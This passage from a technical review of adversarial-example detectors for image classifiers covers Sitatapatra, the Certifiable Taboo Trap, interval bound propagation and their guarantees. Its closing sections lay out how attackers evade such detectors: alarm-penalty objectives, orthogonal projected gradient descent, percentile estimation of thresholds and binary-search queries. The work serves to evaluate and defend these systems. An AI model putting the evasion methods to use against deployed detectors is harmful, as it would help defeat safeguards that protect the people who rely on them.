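There are infinitely many polynomials to choose from, but many of them are equivalent as keys. For example, a² + a + 1 < 1.36 and 2a² + 3a + 5 < 6 both permit activations from 0 to 0.28. Quadratics that open upwards and are below their limits at zero differ as alarms only in where their permitted ranges end.

Even two different thresholds don't guarantee two different networks, because of the same rescaling problem that affects the Taboo Trap. If we ignore the guard, shrinking one layer's activations by a factor of about 39 and enlarging the next layer's weights to match turns a network trained for the 10.9 threshold into one that fits the 0.28 threshold. An adversarial example for either network would always work on the other, despite the different keys. The penalty doesn't prevent training from producing such a pair.

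Shumailov, Gao and colleagues found that keys can be too similar. They trained LeNet5 copies with different keys and attacked each copy with Carlini-Wagner examples made on the others. Examples made on the 0.22 network reduced the accuracy of the 0.28 network almost as much as they reduced the accuracy of the 0.22 network itself. Examples made on the 0.28 network transferred less well to the 0.22 network.

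The examples may transfer because training with nearly identical penalties produces similar networks. Overlapping ranges are a less likely explanation. Although any activation below 0.22 is also below 0.28, the two networks have different weights, so an image that keeps activations below 0.22 in one may not do so in the other. The ranges also govern the alarm, while the transfer result concerns labels. If overlap were the cause, examples going from the 0.22 network to the 0.28 network should have been harder to detect than those going in the opposite direction, but they were easier to detect. Similarity between the networks doesn't explain why transfer worked better in one direction, which may be due to chance differences between training runs.

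Shumailov, Gao and colleagues suggest using different polynomials in different parts of a network to get more keys. Ten layers with four choices each would give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. If the three keys with only an upper threshold are interchangeable, that falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Neither number measures how many copies would resist each other's adversarial examples, because two networks that differ in one layer out of ten may be almost the same.

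Training costs set a much lower limit on the number of keys. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues suggest giving each bank its own key and dividing mass-market devices into perhaps several dozen families, each with a shared key. They consider individual keys impractical for devices that sell for a few dollars. Some makers of pay-TV smartcards used families in this way to stop attacks from spreading. With 36 equally common families, an attacker who buys one camera has a 1 in 36 chance that its key matches that of a randomly chosen target, and can improve those odds by buying more cameras.

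### Do adversarial examples still transfer?

The main tests use a grey-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to one keyed copy of the network, uses it to craft adversarial examples, and sends them to a copy with a different key. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues tuned each network to keep its false positive rate below 1%.

Sitatapatra states that its detector can catch more than 95% of all adversarial examples on ResNet18. The paper's table supports this for Carlini-Wagner examples but not for every attack. The detector caught 7–8% of DeepFool examples and about 0.3% of PGD examples. The PGD rate is below the 1% limit on false alarms, so the detector could flag ordinary images just as often. The Taboo Trap caught 94% of PGD examples on the same architecture, though those attacks targeted the protected network directly and may have used different settings.

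The missed examples are less of a problem than these figures suggest, because many of them don't fool the second network. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues found that large changes tended to transfer to it and set off the alarm, while small, finely adjusted ones tended to do neither. The danger to the manufacturer is an example that transfers without setting off the alarm.

Such examples seem to be common on LeNet5. The table below gives the accuracy gap, which is how many percentage points more accurate the second copy was than the first, which was used to make the examples. A large gap means the attack transferred badly. "Confident" examples are those the attacker refined until the first copy gave the wrong class a probability above 0.999. The learning rate is the size of the attack's steps.

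| Attack | Ordinary networks: gap | Detector only: gap | Detector only: detected | Detector and guard: gap | Detector and guard: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 9 | 0% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.6 | 3 | 11 | 0.2% | 11 | 22% |
| Carlini-Wagner, learning rate 1.0 | 60 | 90 | 1% | 79 | 5% |
| Confident Carlini-Wagner, learning rate 0.5 | 12 | 58 | 2% | 25 | 16% |
| Confident Carlini-Wagner, learning rate 1.0 | 5 | 45 | 6% | 13 | 24% |

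Training with different keys did more than rescale the same network. With the detector alone, the gap for confident examples at a learning rate of 1.0 rose from 5 points to 45.

Adding the guard raised the detection rate for those examples from 6% to 24%, but it also cut the gap from 45 points to 13. If the attack fooled its own network every time, as is usual for Carlini-Wagner, at most 55% of the examples got a wrong label without an alarm when the detector worked alone, and at least 63% did when the guard was added. In this test, the full system protected LeNet5 less well than the detector alone, although both were better than the ordinary network, where 95% of the examples succeeded.

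Shumailov, Gao and colleagues attribute the weak results to LeNet5's small number of feature maps, which leaves less room for the detector and guard. That may be right, but it would mean that Sitatapatra shares a weakness with the Taboo Trap, which also did worst on networks with little spare capacity.

Sitatapatra adds little computation at run time, 7.5% for LeNet5 and 5.4% for ResNet18. For M-CifarNet the stated figure is 0.6%, but the operation counts printed beside it give 0.8%. The guard accounts for more than nine-tenths of the extra computation on ResNet18. The counts also cast some doubt on treating M-CifarNet as the network for cheap devices, because it needs nearly five times as many operations per image as this version of ResNet18.

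### Tracing an example to its key

If different keys leave different marks on adversarial examples, the manufacturer may be able to tell which copy an attacker used. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues made adversarial examples on networks with the four published keys, trained a support vector machine on 5,000 of them to recognise the source, and tested it on another 10,000.

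Sitatapatra reports an overall F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are correct) with recall (the share of a key's examples that the tracer attributes to it). With one guess per image, the pooled score equals the share of images traced correctly. It was 0.72 for FGSM examples and 0.40 for a mixture of FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples. Random guessing among four keys would score about 0.25.

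For FGSM, the tracer's precision and recall were about 90% on the two most distinctive keys. It often confused the 0.22 and 0.28 keys, and only a little over half of its attributions to them were correct. With mixed attacks, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues report recognition rates of 81% and 85% for the distinctive keys, but those figures are precision. Recall fell to 29% and 28%, so the tracer missed about seven in ten of the examples made with those keys. For the 0.22 and 0.28 keys, around two-thirds of its attributions were wrong. These results might be good enough to decide which camera to inspect first, but they are too unreliable to justify accusing a customer.

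The precision of tracing also depends on how the manufacturer assigns keys. A correct match identifies the bank whose camera the attacker used if each bank has its own key, but only narrows the search to 50,000 cameras if that many cheap cameras share one.

Later researchers have made tracing the main aim. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation*, give each buyer a slightly different copy with a built-in tracer, partly to deter attacks. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, try to find the compromised copy from one altered input, which is closer to what an investigator would have after an incident. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) uses a second network to infer the attributes of the network behind an attack. The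 aim is to identify the network on which the attacker made an example, when that example turns up on a different network.

### Different copies without retraining

A manufacturer that wants thousands of keys needs a way to make copies that takes less computation. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) starts from one trained network and alters its output with a secret seed. The simplest method shuffles the network's list of class probabilities, multiplies the shuffled list by a constant (0.8 for CIFAR-10) and adds it to the original list. One copy might pair "cat" with "truck" and another "cat" with "frog", so a change that barely fools one copy may fail on the other. Ten classes allow 10!, or about 3.6 million, shuffles. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 96.3% to 94.0%.

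Another of their methods adds a keyed pattern to the model's output that steers attacks towards different weak spots in each copy. On a dataset of German traffic signs, 0.5% of the adversarial examples made on one copy with the Hop Skip Jump attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, also fooled another copy. For copies trained separately with different random seeds, the figure was 6.5%.

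These results assume that attackers can't read the network's parameters, perhaps because the manufacturer has locked them in tamper-proof hardware. The shuffling method depends heavily on this assumption. Someone who extracted the original network could make an image that it assigns to the wrong class with near certainty. Every copy would give that image the same wrong label, because the class paired with the wrong one gets only 0.8 times its score. Sitatapatra's retraining takes far more computation, but it changes the network itself.

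Buying several copies helps the attacker in either case. Zhang and colleagues designed their own collusion attack, because none existed, and found that their protection weakened gradually as more buyers pooled their copies. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) also considers an attacker who can query several copies, separately or at once. If a product has only a few dozen keys, an attacker could realistically buy a camera from every family.

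### Attacks on the device itself

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues concede that a key doesn't protect the device an attacker is holding. The attacker can observe the device's inputs and outputs and use standard optimisation methods to make adversarial examples for it. The system is supposed to stop those examples from working on devices with other keys.

*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), the follow-up that introduced the Certifiable Taboo Trap, tested Sitatapatra against direct attacks on MNIST. Sitatapatra detected between 0% and 7% of the adversarial examples. In the Taboo Trap's tests on digits, the percentile detector caught 73% of direct FGSM examples at ε = 0.08, but the results are hard to compare because the attack settings differed.

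An attacker who steals one of the bank's cameras, or gets enough time alone with it, can therefore attack its network with very little difficulty and use the results on every other camera with the same key. The bank can respond by installing networks with a new key. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) studies a similar approach, in which the owner replaces a leaked network with a new version designed to resist attacks made on the old one. This assumes that the owner can tell when a network has leaked. Sitatapatra's alarm would give the bank little help in detecting a leak, because it missed at least 93% of the direct attacks.

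## The Certifiable Taboo Trap: computing the thresholds and the guarantee

The Taboo Trap and Sitatapatra have measured detection rates but no guarantee against attacks that their developers didn't try. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020), by the same four researchers as the original Taboo Trap, aims to provide stronger assurance with the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT). The developer calculates how high an activation can go, both on ordinary inputs and under attack, and uses the results to train the network.

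A guarantee would cover every perturbation up to a given size, including those that no known attack finds. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show how testing alone can mislead in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points and found no perturbation of size 0.1 that made a small network misclassify a certain handwritten eight. An exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

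### Where to put a threshold

If the threshold is above the highest activation that ordinary inputs produce, some attacks will go undetected, but a lower threshold will flag some ordinary inputs as attacks.

For example, a unit might compute ReLU(2a − b), with a between 0.2 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3 on natural (unattacked) inputs. Its activation is highest when a is highest and b is lowest, at 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and lowest in the opposite case, at 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. An attacker who can change a and b by up to ε = 0.05 each can raise the activation by up to 0.05 × (2 + 1) = 0.15, so the highest activation under attack is 1.25.

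A threshold of 1.1 can catch attacks only on inputs whose activation starts above 0.95. Although some attacks can reach 1.25, which natural inputs can't, an attack on an input with an activation of 0.5 can raise it only to 0.65, so no threshold of 1.1 or higher will catch it.

The table shows what happens at different thresholds if a and b are independent and evenly spread over their ranges.

| Threshold | Natural inputs flagged | Inputs that a change of 0.05 can put above the threshold |
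|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 3% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 69% |

The detector catches an attack on the input at 0.5 only if the threshold is below 0.65, and a threshold that low flags at least 44% of natural inputs. A real detector monitors many units, which helps because an input in the middle of one unit's range may be near the top of another's. Training can also change the weights so that attacks raise the activation by more than 0.15. But calculating the threshold doesn't remove the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging natural inputs.

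### Calculating the range layer by layer

The developer calculates the ranges with interval bound propagation. They start with the lowest and highest value of each input, work out the lowest and highest value of each activation in the first layer, use those as the input ranges for the second layer, and so on to the end of the network.

The calculation has to treat positive and negative weights differently. A positive weight gives its largest contribution when the input is high, and a negative weight gives its largest when the input is low. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) writes this by splitting the weights W into a positive part W₊ and a negative part W₋:

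l′ = W₊l + W₋u

u′ = W₊u + W₋l

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of a layer's inputs, and l′ and u′ are the limits of its weighted sums. Any bias adds the same constant to l′ and u′. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to l′ and u′ gives the limits of the activation. For the example unit, u′ = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1, as before.

The formula in the CTT paper doesn't show this split, but a working version has to include it. Using the upper limit of every input to calculate the upper limit of the sum would give 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. This threshold is too low and would flag about one natural input in eight.

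Gowal and colleagues use an equivalent form that needs half as many matrix multiplications. They describe each range by its midpoint and its radius (half its width). The weights multiply the midpoints, and the absolute values of the weights multiply the radii. In the example, the midpoints 0.4 and 0.2 give 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the radii 0.2 and 0.1 give 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The range is therefore 0.6 ± 0.5, or 0.1 to 1.1. An attack of size ε = 0.05 adds 0.05 to each input radius, which adds 0.15 to the sum's radius and widens its range to −0.05 to 1.25. After ReLU, the activation lies between 0 and 1.25.

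All this takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It happens before deployment, so the device still makes only one comparison per monitored activation.

### Why the calculated ranges are too wide

The calculated range is exact for a single unit. In later layers it is usually too wide, because the method treats units in the same layer as independent even though they depend on the same inputs.

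We add a second unit, q = ReLU(a), to the first layer and call the original unit p. A unit in the next layer computes r = ReLU(p − q). On natural inputs, p − q = (2a − b) − a = a − b, which is at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Interval bound propagation bounds p and q separately, so it subtracts the minimum of q, 0.2, from the maximum of p, 1.1, and gives an upper limit of 0.9. But p reaches its maximum only when a = 0.6, and q reaches its minimum only when a = 0.2, so no input gives both values.

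A threshold of 0.9 on r would never cause a false alarm on these inputs, but it would also miss every attack of size 0.05, because the highest value r can actually reach under such an attack is 0.6.

The error tends to grow with depth, but Gowal and colleagues found that training can reduce it. If training penalises the worst case computed by interval bound propagation, the weights change until the calculated ranges are fairly tight. Gowal and colleagues start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, because training is otherwise unstable.

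This is still the core of the best methods for training ReLU classifiers with guarantees. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they can prove that their network labels 65.1% of images correctly under any perturbation up to that size. The network they started from, which used adversarial training alone, did better in practice, with 72.4% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, but their verifier couldn't prove anything about the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds each. The provable network came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 79.2% instead of 88.7%.

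The method is harder to apply in CTT than in these classifiers. A certified classifier needs only a range around one image, in which each pixel can change by up to ε, whereas a detector with fixed thresholds needs ranges that cover all ordinary images. If a developer recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values across 50,000 photographs, almost every pixel would range from nearly black to nearly white, so the ranges would admit almost any image, including adversarial ones. Useful thresholds therefore depend heavily on how training changes the network.

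### The mask and the three losses

CTT's key is a random mask of zeros and ones. The penalty and the alarm count only the activations that the mask marks with a one. If a layer has 64 feature maps and the mask picks 32 of them, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible masks, far more keys than Sitatapatra's polynomials offered. But many of these masks are similar, and two random ones share 16 of their 32 feature maps on average.

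A mask alone also doesn't change the classifier's labels. Two copies with the same weights but different masks would give every adversarial example the same wrong label and differ only in their alarms. The key affects the labels only if each copy is trained separately with its own mask.

Training adds up to three losses to the ordinary classification loss. To describe them, let t be a unit's threshold and u its highest activation on natural inputs. Under attack, its calculated range runs from l_ε to u_ε. In simplified form:

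- The detection loss penalises monitored activations that go over the threshold on natural inputs. It is satisfied when u ≤ t.
- The loose loss pushes the top of the range under attack above the threshold, so that u_ε > t.
- The strict loss pushes the whole range under attack above the threshold, so that l_ε > t.

The system has three versions. CTT-lite uses only the detection loss, which makes it close to the original Taboo Trap. This version has no guarantee. CTT-loose adds the loose loss, and CTT-strict adds the strict one.

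The example unit meets the loose condition with t = 1.1, because u_ε is 1.25, yet an attack can set off the alarm for only 7% of inputs. The condition on r is worse. The calculated upper limit of r is 0.9 on natural inputs and 1.1 under attack, so a threshold of 0.9 meets the condition, even though no attack of that size can push r above 0.6. Interval bound propagation can prove that an activation stays below some value, but not that any input reaches that value, which is what the loose loss relies on it to prove.

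### What an alarm proves

The calculated ranges can support a guarantee about ordinary inputs. If all ordinary inputs fall inside the bounds that the developer profiled in training, and the thresholds are at or above the calculated limits, then CTT cannot flag an ordinary input, so any input it flags must be something else. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe this guarantee as one-sided, since inputs that CTT flags are certain to be adversarial but it can miss attacks.

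CTT-strict is supposed to add a guarantee that every adversarial input of a certain size sets off the alarm. Both guarantees depend on ordinary test inputs staying within the bounds profiled in training. The CTT paper treats this as a reasonable assumption because the training and test data come from the same distribution.

A detector can flag ordinary images even when they come from the same distribution as the training images. If a developer records the highest value of some quantity over N training images, the chance that the next image from that distribution exceeds it is at most 1/(N + 1), or about 0.002% for 50,000 images. But a detector that checks 1,000 such quantities could find at least one out of bounds in up to 2% of ordinary images. Looser calculated limits lower this rate but also let more attacks through.

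CTT's own tests show that ordinary images do set off the alarm. On CIFAR-10 the false positive rate of CTT-strict was 3.0%. Either some clean test images fell outside the bounds or the thresholds were lower than the calculated limits, and in both cases the guarantee fails for those images. In every million ordinary images, the guarantee would wrongly certify about 30,000 as adversarial. (A real change in the inputs would do much more damage.)

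The bounds also depend on trustworthy training data. Anderson warns that building in alarms during training won't help if the adversary has access to the training pipeline. Minimum and maximum values look especially fragile because one planted example can move them. In the example, a single training input with a = 0.8 would raise the calculated limit from 1.1 to 1.5. Attacks of size 0.05 on the other inputs can't get above 1.25, so they wouldn't set off an alarm. Anderson also describes attacks that change only the order of the training data, leaving the data and labels clean.

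### Can the strict guarantee hold?

Read literally, the strict condition contradicts the detection condition. The attacker can change each input by any amount from zero to ε, so the inputs under attack include the natural inputs, and the lowest activation under attack can't be higher than the lowest natural activation. If no natural input has an activation above t, then l_ε is at most t. In the example, l_ε would have to be above 1.1, but it is 0.

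A strict guarantee requires every change of the stated size to take the input out of the region that the detector accepts. Counting only large enough changes, and so leaving out a zone around each natural input, doesn't ensure this. An attack can lower the example unit's activation as easily as raise it, so the detector would also need units that respond to changes in the opposite direction. Even with both kinds of unit, an input in the middle of the natural range can move by 0.05 and stay within it.

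That isn't hopeless in principle, because natural images occupy a thin region of input space. Suppose that natural inputs always have a = b, with both between 0.2 and 0.6. A unit that computes ReLU(a − b) is then zero on every natural input. With a threshold of zero, it catches any attacker who raises a and lowers b. But interval bound propagation treats a and b as independent and gives the unit an upper limit of 0.4, so a threshold set there misses any attack that keeps a − b at or below 0.4. A threshold measured on the training data would work much better here than a calculated one. Neither would catch an attacker who raises a and b equally within their natural range, since the result is another natural input.

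Likewise, brightening every pixel of a photograph by 8/255 gives another ordinary photograph. A detector that flagged every change of that size would also flag a slightly different exposure. The strict loss may still be useful, because it can push activations in a helpful direction even if the loss never reaches zero, but measured detection rates would have to show this, since the proof would not apply.

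### Guarantees that can hold

The contradiction disappears if the detector only has to catch changes that produce a wrong label. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses such a definition. The system succeeds on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. It therefore doesn't have to reject a harmless change in brightness, as long as it still labels the image correctly.

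Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) build such a system with interval bound propagation in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. They give the network extra output classes that mean "abstain". For each wrong class k, they check that over the whole range of altered images, either the correct class or an abstain class scores higher than k. They calculate the score ranges around one image at a time, so no threshold has to fit the whole dataset.

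Tramèr reports that an earlier certified detector with one abstain class succeeded on only 37% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Certified classifiers, which cannot reject inputs, perform similarly at the same ε. Gowal and colleagues reached 32% in 2018, and Melis and colleagues reached 35.8% in 2026. A network with a specialised architecture reaches 40.4%.

Tramèr's main theorem helps explain why detection isn't an easy alternative to robust classification. If a detector works for changes up to ε, it can be used to build a classifier that works up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search must succeed because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.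 The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data is what currently limits robust classifiers. A detector is therefore suspicious if it seems far more robust at ε than the best classifiers are at ε/2, as 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined did.

Zhang and colleagues guarantee that no attack within a size limit ε gets through, but their method raises more false alarms. It uses the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest score. If a change within the limit can only shift the scores by a bounded amount, an attack that flips the label must still have a small margin. Rejecting every input whose margin is below a calculated value therefore catches every such attack. Lu and colleagues tried a similar quick confidence check, but Zhang and colleagues derive the cut-off from a proof.

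The provable limit on how fast the scores can change is usually so loose for a standard network that the detector would reject nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues mostly replace it with a local estimate, and can then certify only part of what they catch, between 62% and 82% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network. One of their detectors still rejected 93.6% of ordinary images on CIFAR-10 with an L2 perturbation of 0.5. Adversarial training of the classifier cut this to 32.2%. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation of 0.1, they report catching every successful attack they tested with a false positive rate of 3.6%.

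Which side of the guarantee matters more depends on the application. A door lock that can ask for a PIN may tolerate many false alarms if it misses no attacks. If its condition holds, CTT's one-sided guarantee suits a system where each alarm is hard to handle.

### What CTT detected

On MNIST, CTT-lite caught about 1% of the adversarial examples from most attacks, no better than flagging 1% of images at random. CTT-loose and CTT-strict caught between 90% and 100%. The added losses made a large difference there, even though the loose loss guarantees little and the strict condition can't be met.

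CIFAR-10 was much harder. These are the results for CTT-strict at its false positive rate of 3.0%:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 93–96% |
| BIM | 11–17% |
| PGD | 17–50% |
| Carlini-Wagner | about 14% |

BIM is the many-step version of FGSM, with the same kind of limit on how much each pixel can change. A guarantee for all changes of a given size doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change, so it can't hold for one attack and fail for the other. Unless BIM's changes were all outside the sizes the guarantee covers, these results show that it doesn't hold on CIFAR-10.

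The detector flagged BIM examples at roughly four to six times its false positive rate, but missed at least 83% of them. The FGSM figure is nearly irrelevant when an attacker can choose the method.

These results at least pass Tramèr's plausibility test. Tramèr estimates a detector's overall success by subtracting from 100% its false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For BIM this leaves at most 14%, even before subtracting the classifier's errors, so the results don't imply an unbelievably good classifier. The high MNIST figures aren't suspicious either, because robust classifiers for MNIST exist. Melis and colleagues prove 94.0% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3. By the reverse of Tramèr's argument, this corresponds to a slow detector with about 94% success at ε = 0.6.

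### What a few more false alarms buy

On FashionMNIST, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 3% added about 20 percentage points to the detection rate. Similarly, lowering the example unit's threshold from 1.1 to 1.0 flags 3% of natural inputs and raises the share of inputs on which an attack can set off the alarm from 7% to 19%. Both results suggest that many adversarial examples end up just below the threshold.

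If the detection rate rises by 20 percentage points and the false positive rate by 2, most of the additional alarms will be false when fewer than about one input in 11 is an attack.

### Why the classifier gets easier to fool

CTT's training also reduces the classifier's accuracy on adversarial inputs. This may be because the loose and strict losses favour units that react strongly to small changes in the input, since strong reactions set off the alarm. The absolute values of the example unit's weights currently add up to 3, but they would have to add up to more than 12 for input changes of only 0.05 to push its activation from 0.5 past a threshold of 1.1.

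The units that make the alarm sensitive also feed the classifier. If an attacker's small change makes their activations jump, the scores in the last layer are likely to jump too, which makes the label easier to change. Robust training with interval bound propagation instead narrows the ranges that activations can take under attack until the label can't change.

Detection rates alone don't reflect this drawback. The operator needs to know how many attacked images get a wrong label without an alarm. Suppose a network labels 40% of attacked images correctly and the detector catches 20% of the rest. Then 48% of attacked images are mislabeled without an alarm. If CTT's training doubles the detection rate to 40% but cuts accuracy under attack to 10%, that figure rises to 54%. These numbers are invented, but a fair evaluation would report the real ones. Even with good detection, the sensitivity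 is a problem if the operator later raises the thresholds to get rid of false alarms, because the network is now easier to attack than the original.

### Attacks that ignore the alarm

Standard FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks do not account for the alarm, so CTT's results have the same gap as the Taboo Trap's. Tramèr names this gap as a primary reason so many detectors appear to beat the best classifiers: developers show that a detector can catch certain fixed attacks and conclude that it can catch all attacks.

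With a valid strict guarantee this wouldn't matter, because the guarantee would cover all changes, including those designed to evade the detector. Without one, the most important test is against an attacker who tries to evade the detector. On CIFAR-10, roughly half or more of the examples from each of BIM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD got past CTT-strict, even though these attacks weren't designed to evade it.

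## How an attacker can learn the ranges and stay inside them

The attacker's goal against any detector, as *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) defines it, is an altered input that gets a wrong label and for which the warning function returns False. For range restriction, the attacker needs a perturbation δ that meets three conditions:

- No input value changes by more than ε.
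- The network gives x + δ a wrong label.
- Every monitored activation stays at or below its threshold.

An ordinary attack already searches for a small change that alters the label, and an attacker who knows the ranges can add staying inside them as a third condition. The detector protects an image only if no perturbation meets all three. The Taboo Trap's 94% detection rate for PGD on ResNet18 shows only that the perturbations PGD finds usually break a threshold. Other perturbations may change the label without breaking one.

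### A picture with two pixels

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, p and q, and the network answers "stop" if p + q is below 1 and "go" otherwise. The original picture has p = q = 0.4, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.15. The detector monitors one unit, which computes ReLU(3p − q), and its threshold is 1.0. (The last column of the table is for a second unit, added below.)

| Picture | p | q | p + q | Label | 3p − q | 3q − p |
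|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | stop | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | go | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1.01 | go | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Genuine "go" picture | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | go | 1.60 | 1.60 |

FGSM raises both pixels as far as it can. This changes the label, but the unit's activation reaches 1.1 and sets off the alarm. An attacker who takes the threshold into account raises p by only 0.06. The label still changes, but the unit's activation reaches only 0.83, which doesn't set off the alarm.

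Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Within the attacker's limits, the "go" picture with the lowest activation has p = 0.45 and q = 0.55, which gives an activation of 0.8. The original picture has the same activation, so any threshold low enough to catch every attack on the original picture would flag that picture too.

A second monitored unit, ReLU(3q − p), stops the attack if its threshold is also 1.0. Adding the conditions 3p − q ≤ 1 and 3q − p ≤ 1 gives p + q ≤ 1, so the only "go" picture that can pass is p = q = 0.5. Slightly lower thresholds exclude that one too, so no attack can succeed at any ε, but the detector also flags every genuine "go" picture. To let through the genuine "go" picture in the table, both thresholds have to rise to 1.6, and then even the FGSM picture passes.

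A real detector also has to accept ordinary images of every class. If it monitors only first-layer units and uses only upper thresholds, each threshold rejects the inputs on one side of a flat surface, so any blend of two accepted images is also accepted. As a "stop" picture is blended into a "go" picture, the label changes at some point, and the detector doesn't flag the blend there. Thresholds in deeper layers, or ranges with gaps such as the Taboo Trap's f₃, could in principle create a strip of flagged inputs between the classes. The strip would protect an image only if every unflagged input with a wrong label were more than ε away from that image.

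### The attacker can reuse the training penalty

Real networks have thousands of inputs, so attackers search with gradients. The usual method adds a penalty for the alarm to the objective that changes the label:

minimise L_label + λ Σ max(0, aⱼ − tⱼ)

Here L_label is a number that falls as the network gets closer to predicting the wrong label, aⱼ is a monitored activation and tⱼ is its threshold. The penalty is much the same as the one used to train the network, but the attacker follows its gradient to adjust the pixels, whereas the developer used it to adjust the weights.

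Some detectors include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, which makes an attacker do extra work. The Taboo Trap family lacks this protection because training a network to keep its activations within the ranges requires a penalty with a usable gradient, and an attacker can use such a penalty too.

Choosing λ is hard for the attacker. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes a common failure called perturbation waste. If λ is too large, the search keeps making the image look more normal to the detector after it already passes, and uses up the permitted change before the label flips. If λ is too small, the classifier becomes very confident in the wrong label while the detector still flags the image. The paper's attack works only on whichever condition the image doesn't yet meet,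 and removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other.

In the two-pixel example, the quickest way to change the label is to raise p and q equally. If the attacker removes the part of that step that changes the monitored activation, 3p − q, the remaining step raises q three times as fast as p. The activation then stays at 0.8 as p and q rise to 0.45 and 0.55, where the label changes.

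### Estimating the ranges from ordinary inputs

So far the attacker has known the thresholds. A developer can keep them secret, but anyone who has the weights can estimate the thresholds by running ordinary images through the network.

An attacker can estimate safe limits because the detector's false positive rate is low. If the rate is below 1%, at most 1% of ordinary images can have a maximum activation above the threshold in any given layer, so the 99th percentile of a layer's maxima can't be higher than its threshold. An attacker can find this percentile by running a few thousand ordinary images and recording each image's largest activation in each layer. Apart from sampling error, an altered image that stays below the percentile in every layer won't set off the alarm. In the earlier example with five training images, the maxima after retraining ran from 2.6 to 3.0 and the threshold was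 3.1, so an attacker could stay below 3.0 and avoid the alarm without knowing the threshold.

Ranges with gaps take a little more work to learn. For f₃, an attacker would plot how often each activation value occurs on ordinary images and see that almost no values fall between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4.

The same approach works when the developer hides which units the alarm monitors, as CTT does with its random masks, because an attacker who keeps every activation within its ordinary range doesn't need to know which ones are monitored. Hiding the units can still make the attack harder. If the mask picks 32 of 64 feature maps, the attacker has to satisfy twice as many constraints as necessary, and at a small ε there may be no perturbation that satisfies them all.

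### Asking the alarm

An attacker can estimate a safe limit from ordinary images, but it may be well below the real threshold. An attacker who can see whether an input triggers the alarm can find the threshold itself. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attackers can work out the transform function by feeding in various inputs.

Suppose a threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 10. The attacker prepares an input that gives the monitored unit an activation of 5 and keeps the other units' activations low. If this doesn't trigger the alarm, the threshold is between 5 and 10, and the attacker tries 7.5 next. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 10/1,024, or just under 0.01. The Taboo Trap has one threshold per layer, so about 100 queries would be enough for a ten-layer network. Separate thresholds for 60,000 units would take about 600,000 queries.

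Learning the ranges is much easier when there are few possible keys. Sitatapatra's four published keys each give a different pair of responses to activations of 0.25 and 9, so an attacker who could set one monitored activation to each value would identify the key with two queries.

These counts assume that the attacker can calculate the activation, which requires the weights, and can find an input that produces it without disturbing other monitored units. Finding such an input may be difficult in deep layers, where one change in the input affects thousands of activations.

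### What the attacker may lack

A black-box attacker can't see the activations, so it can't aim for a value of 5 or follow the penalty's gradient. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump could treat the alarm as one more label, but it would need many queries. The attacker could also train a substitute network, but the substitute's units and their ranges don't correspond to the target's.

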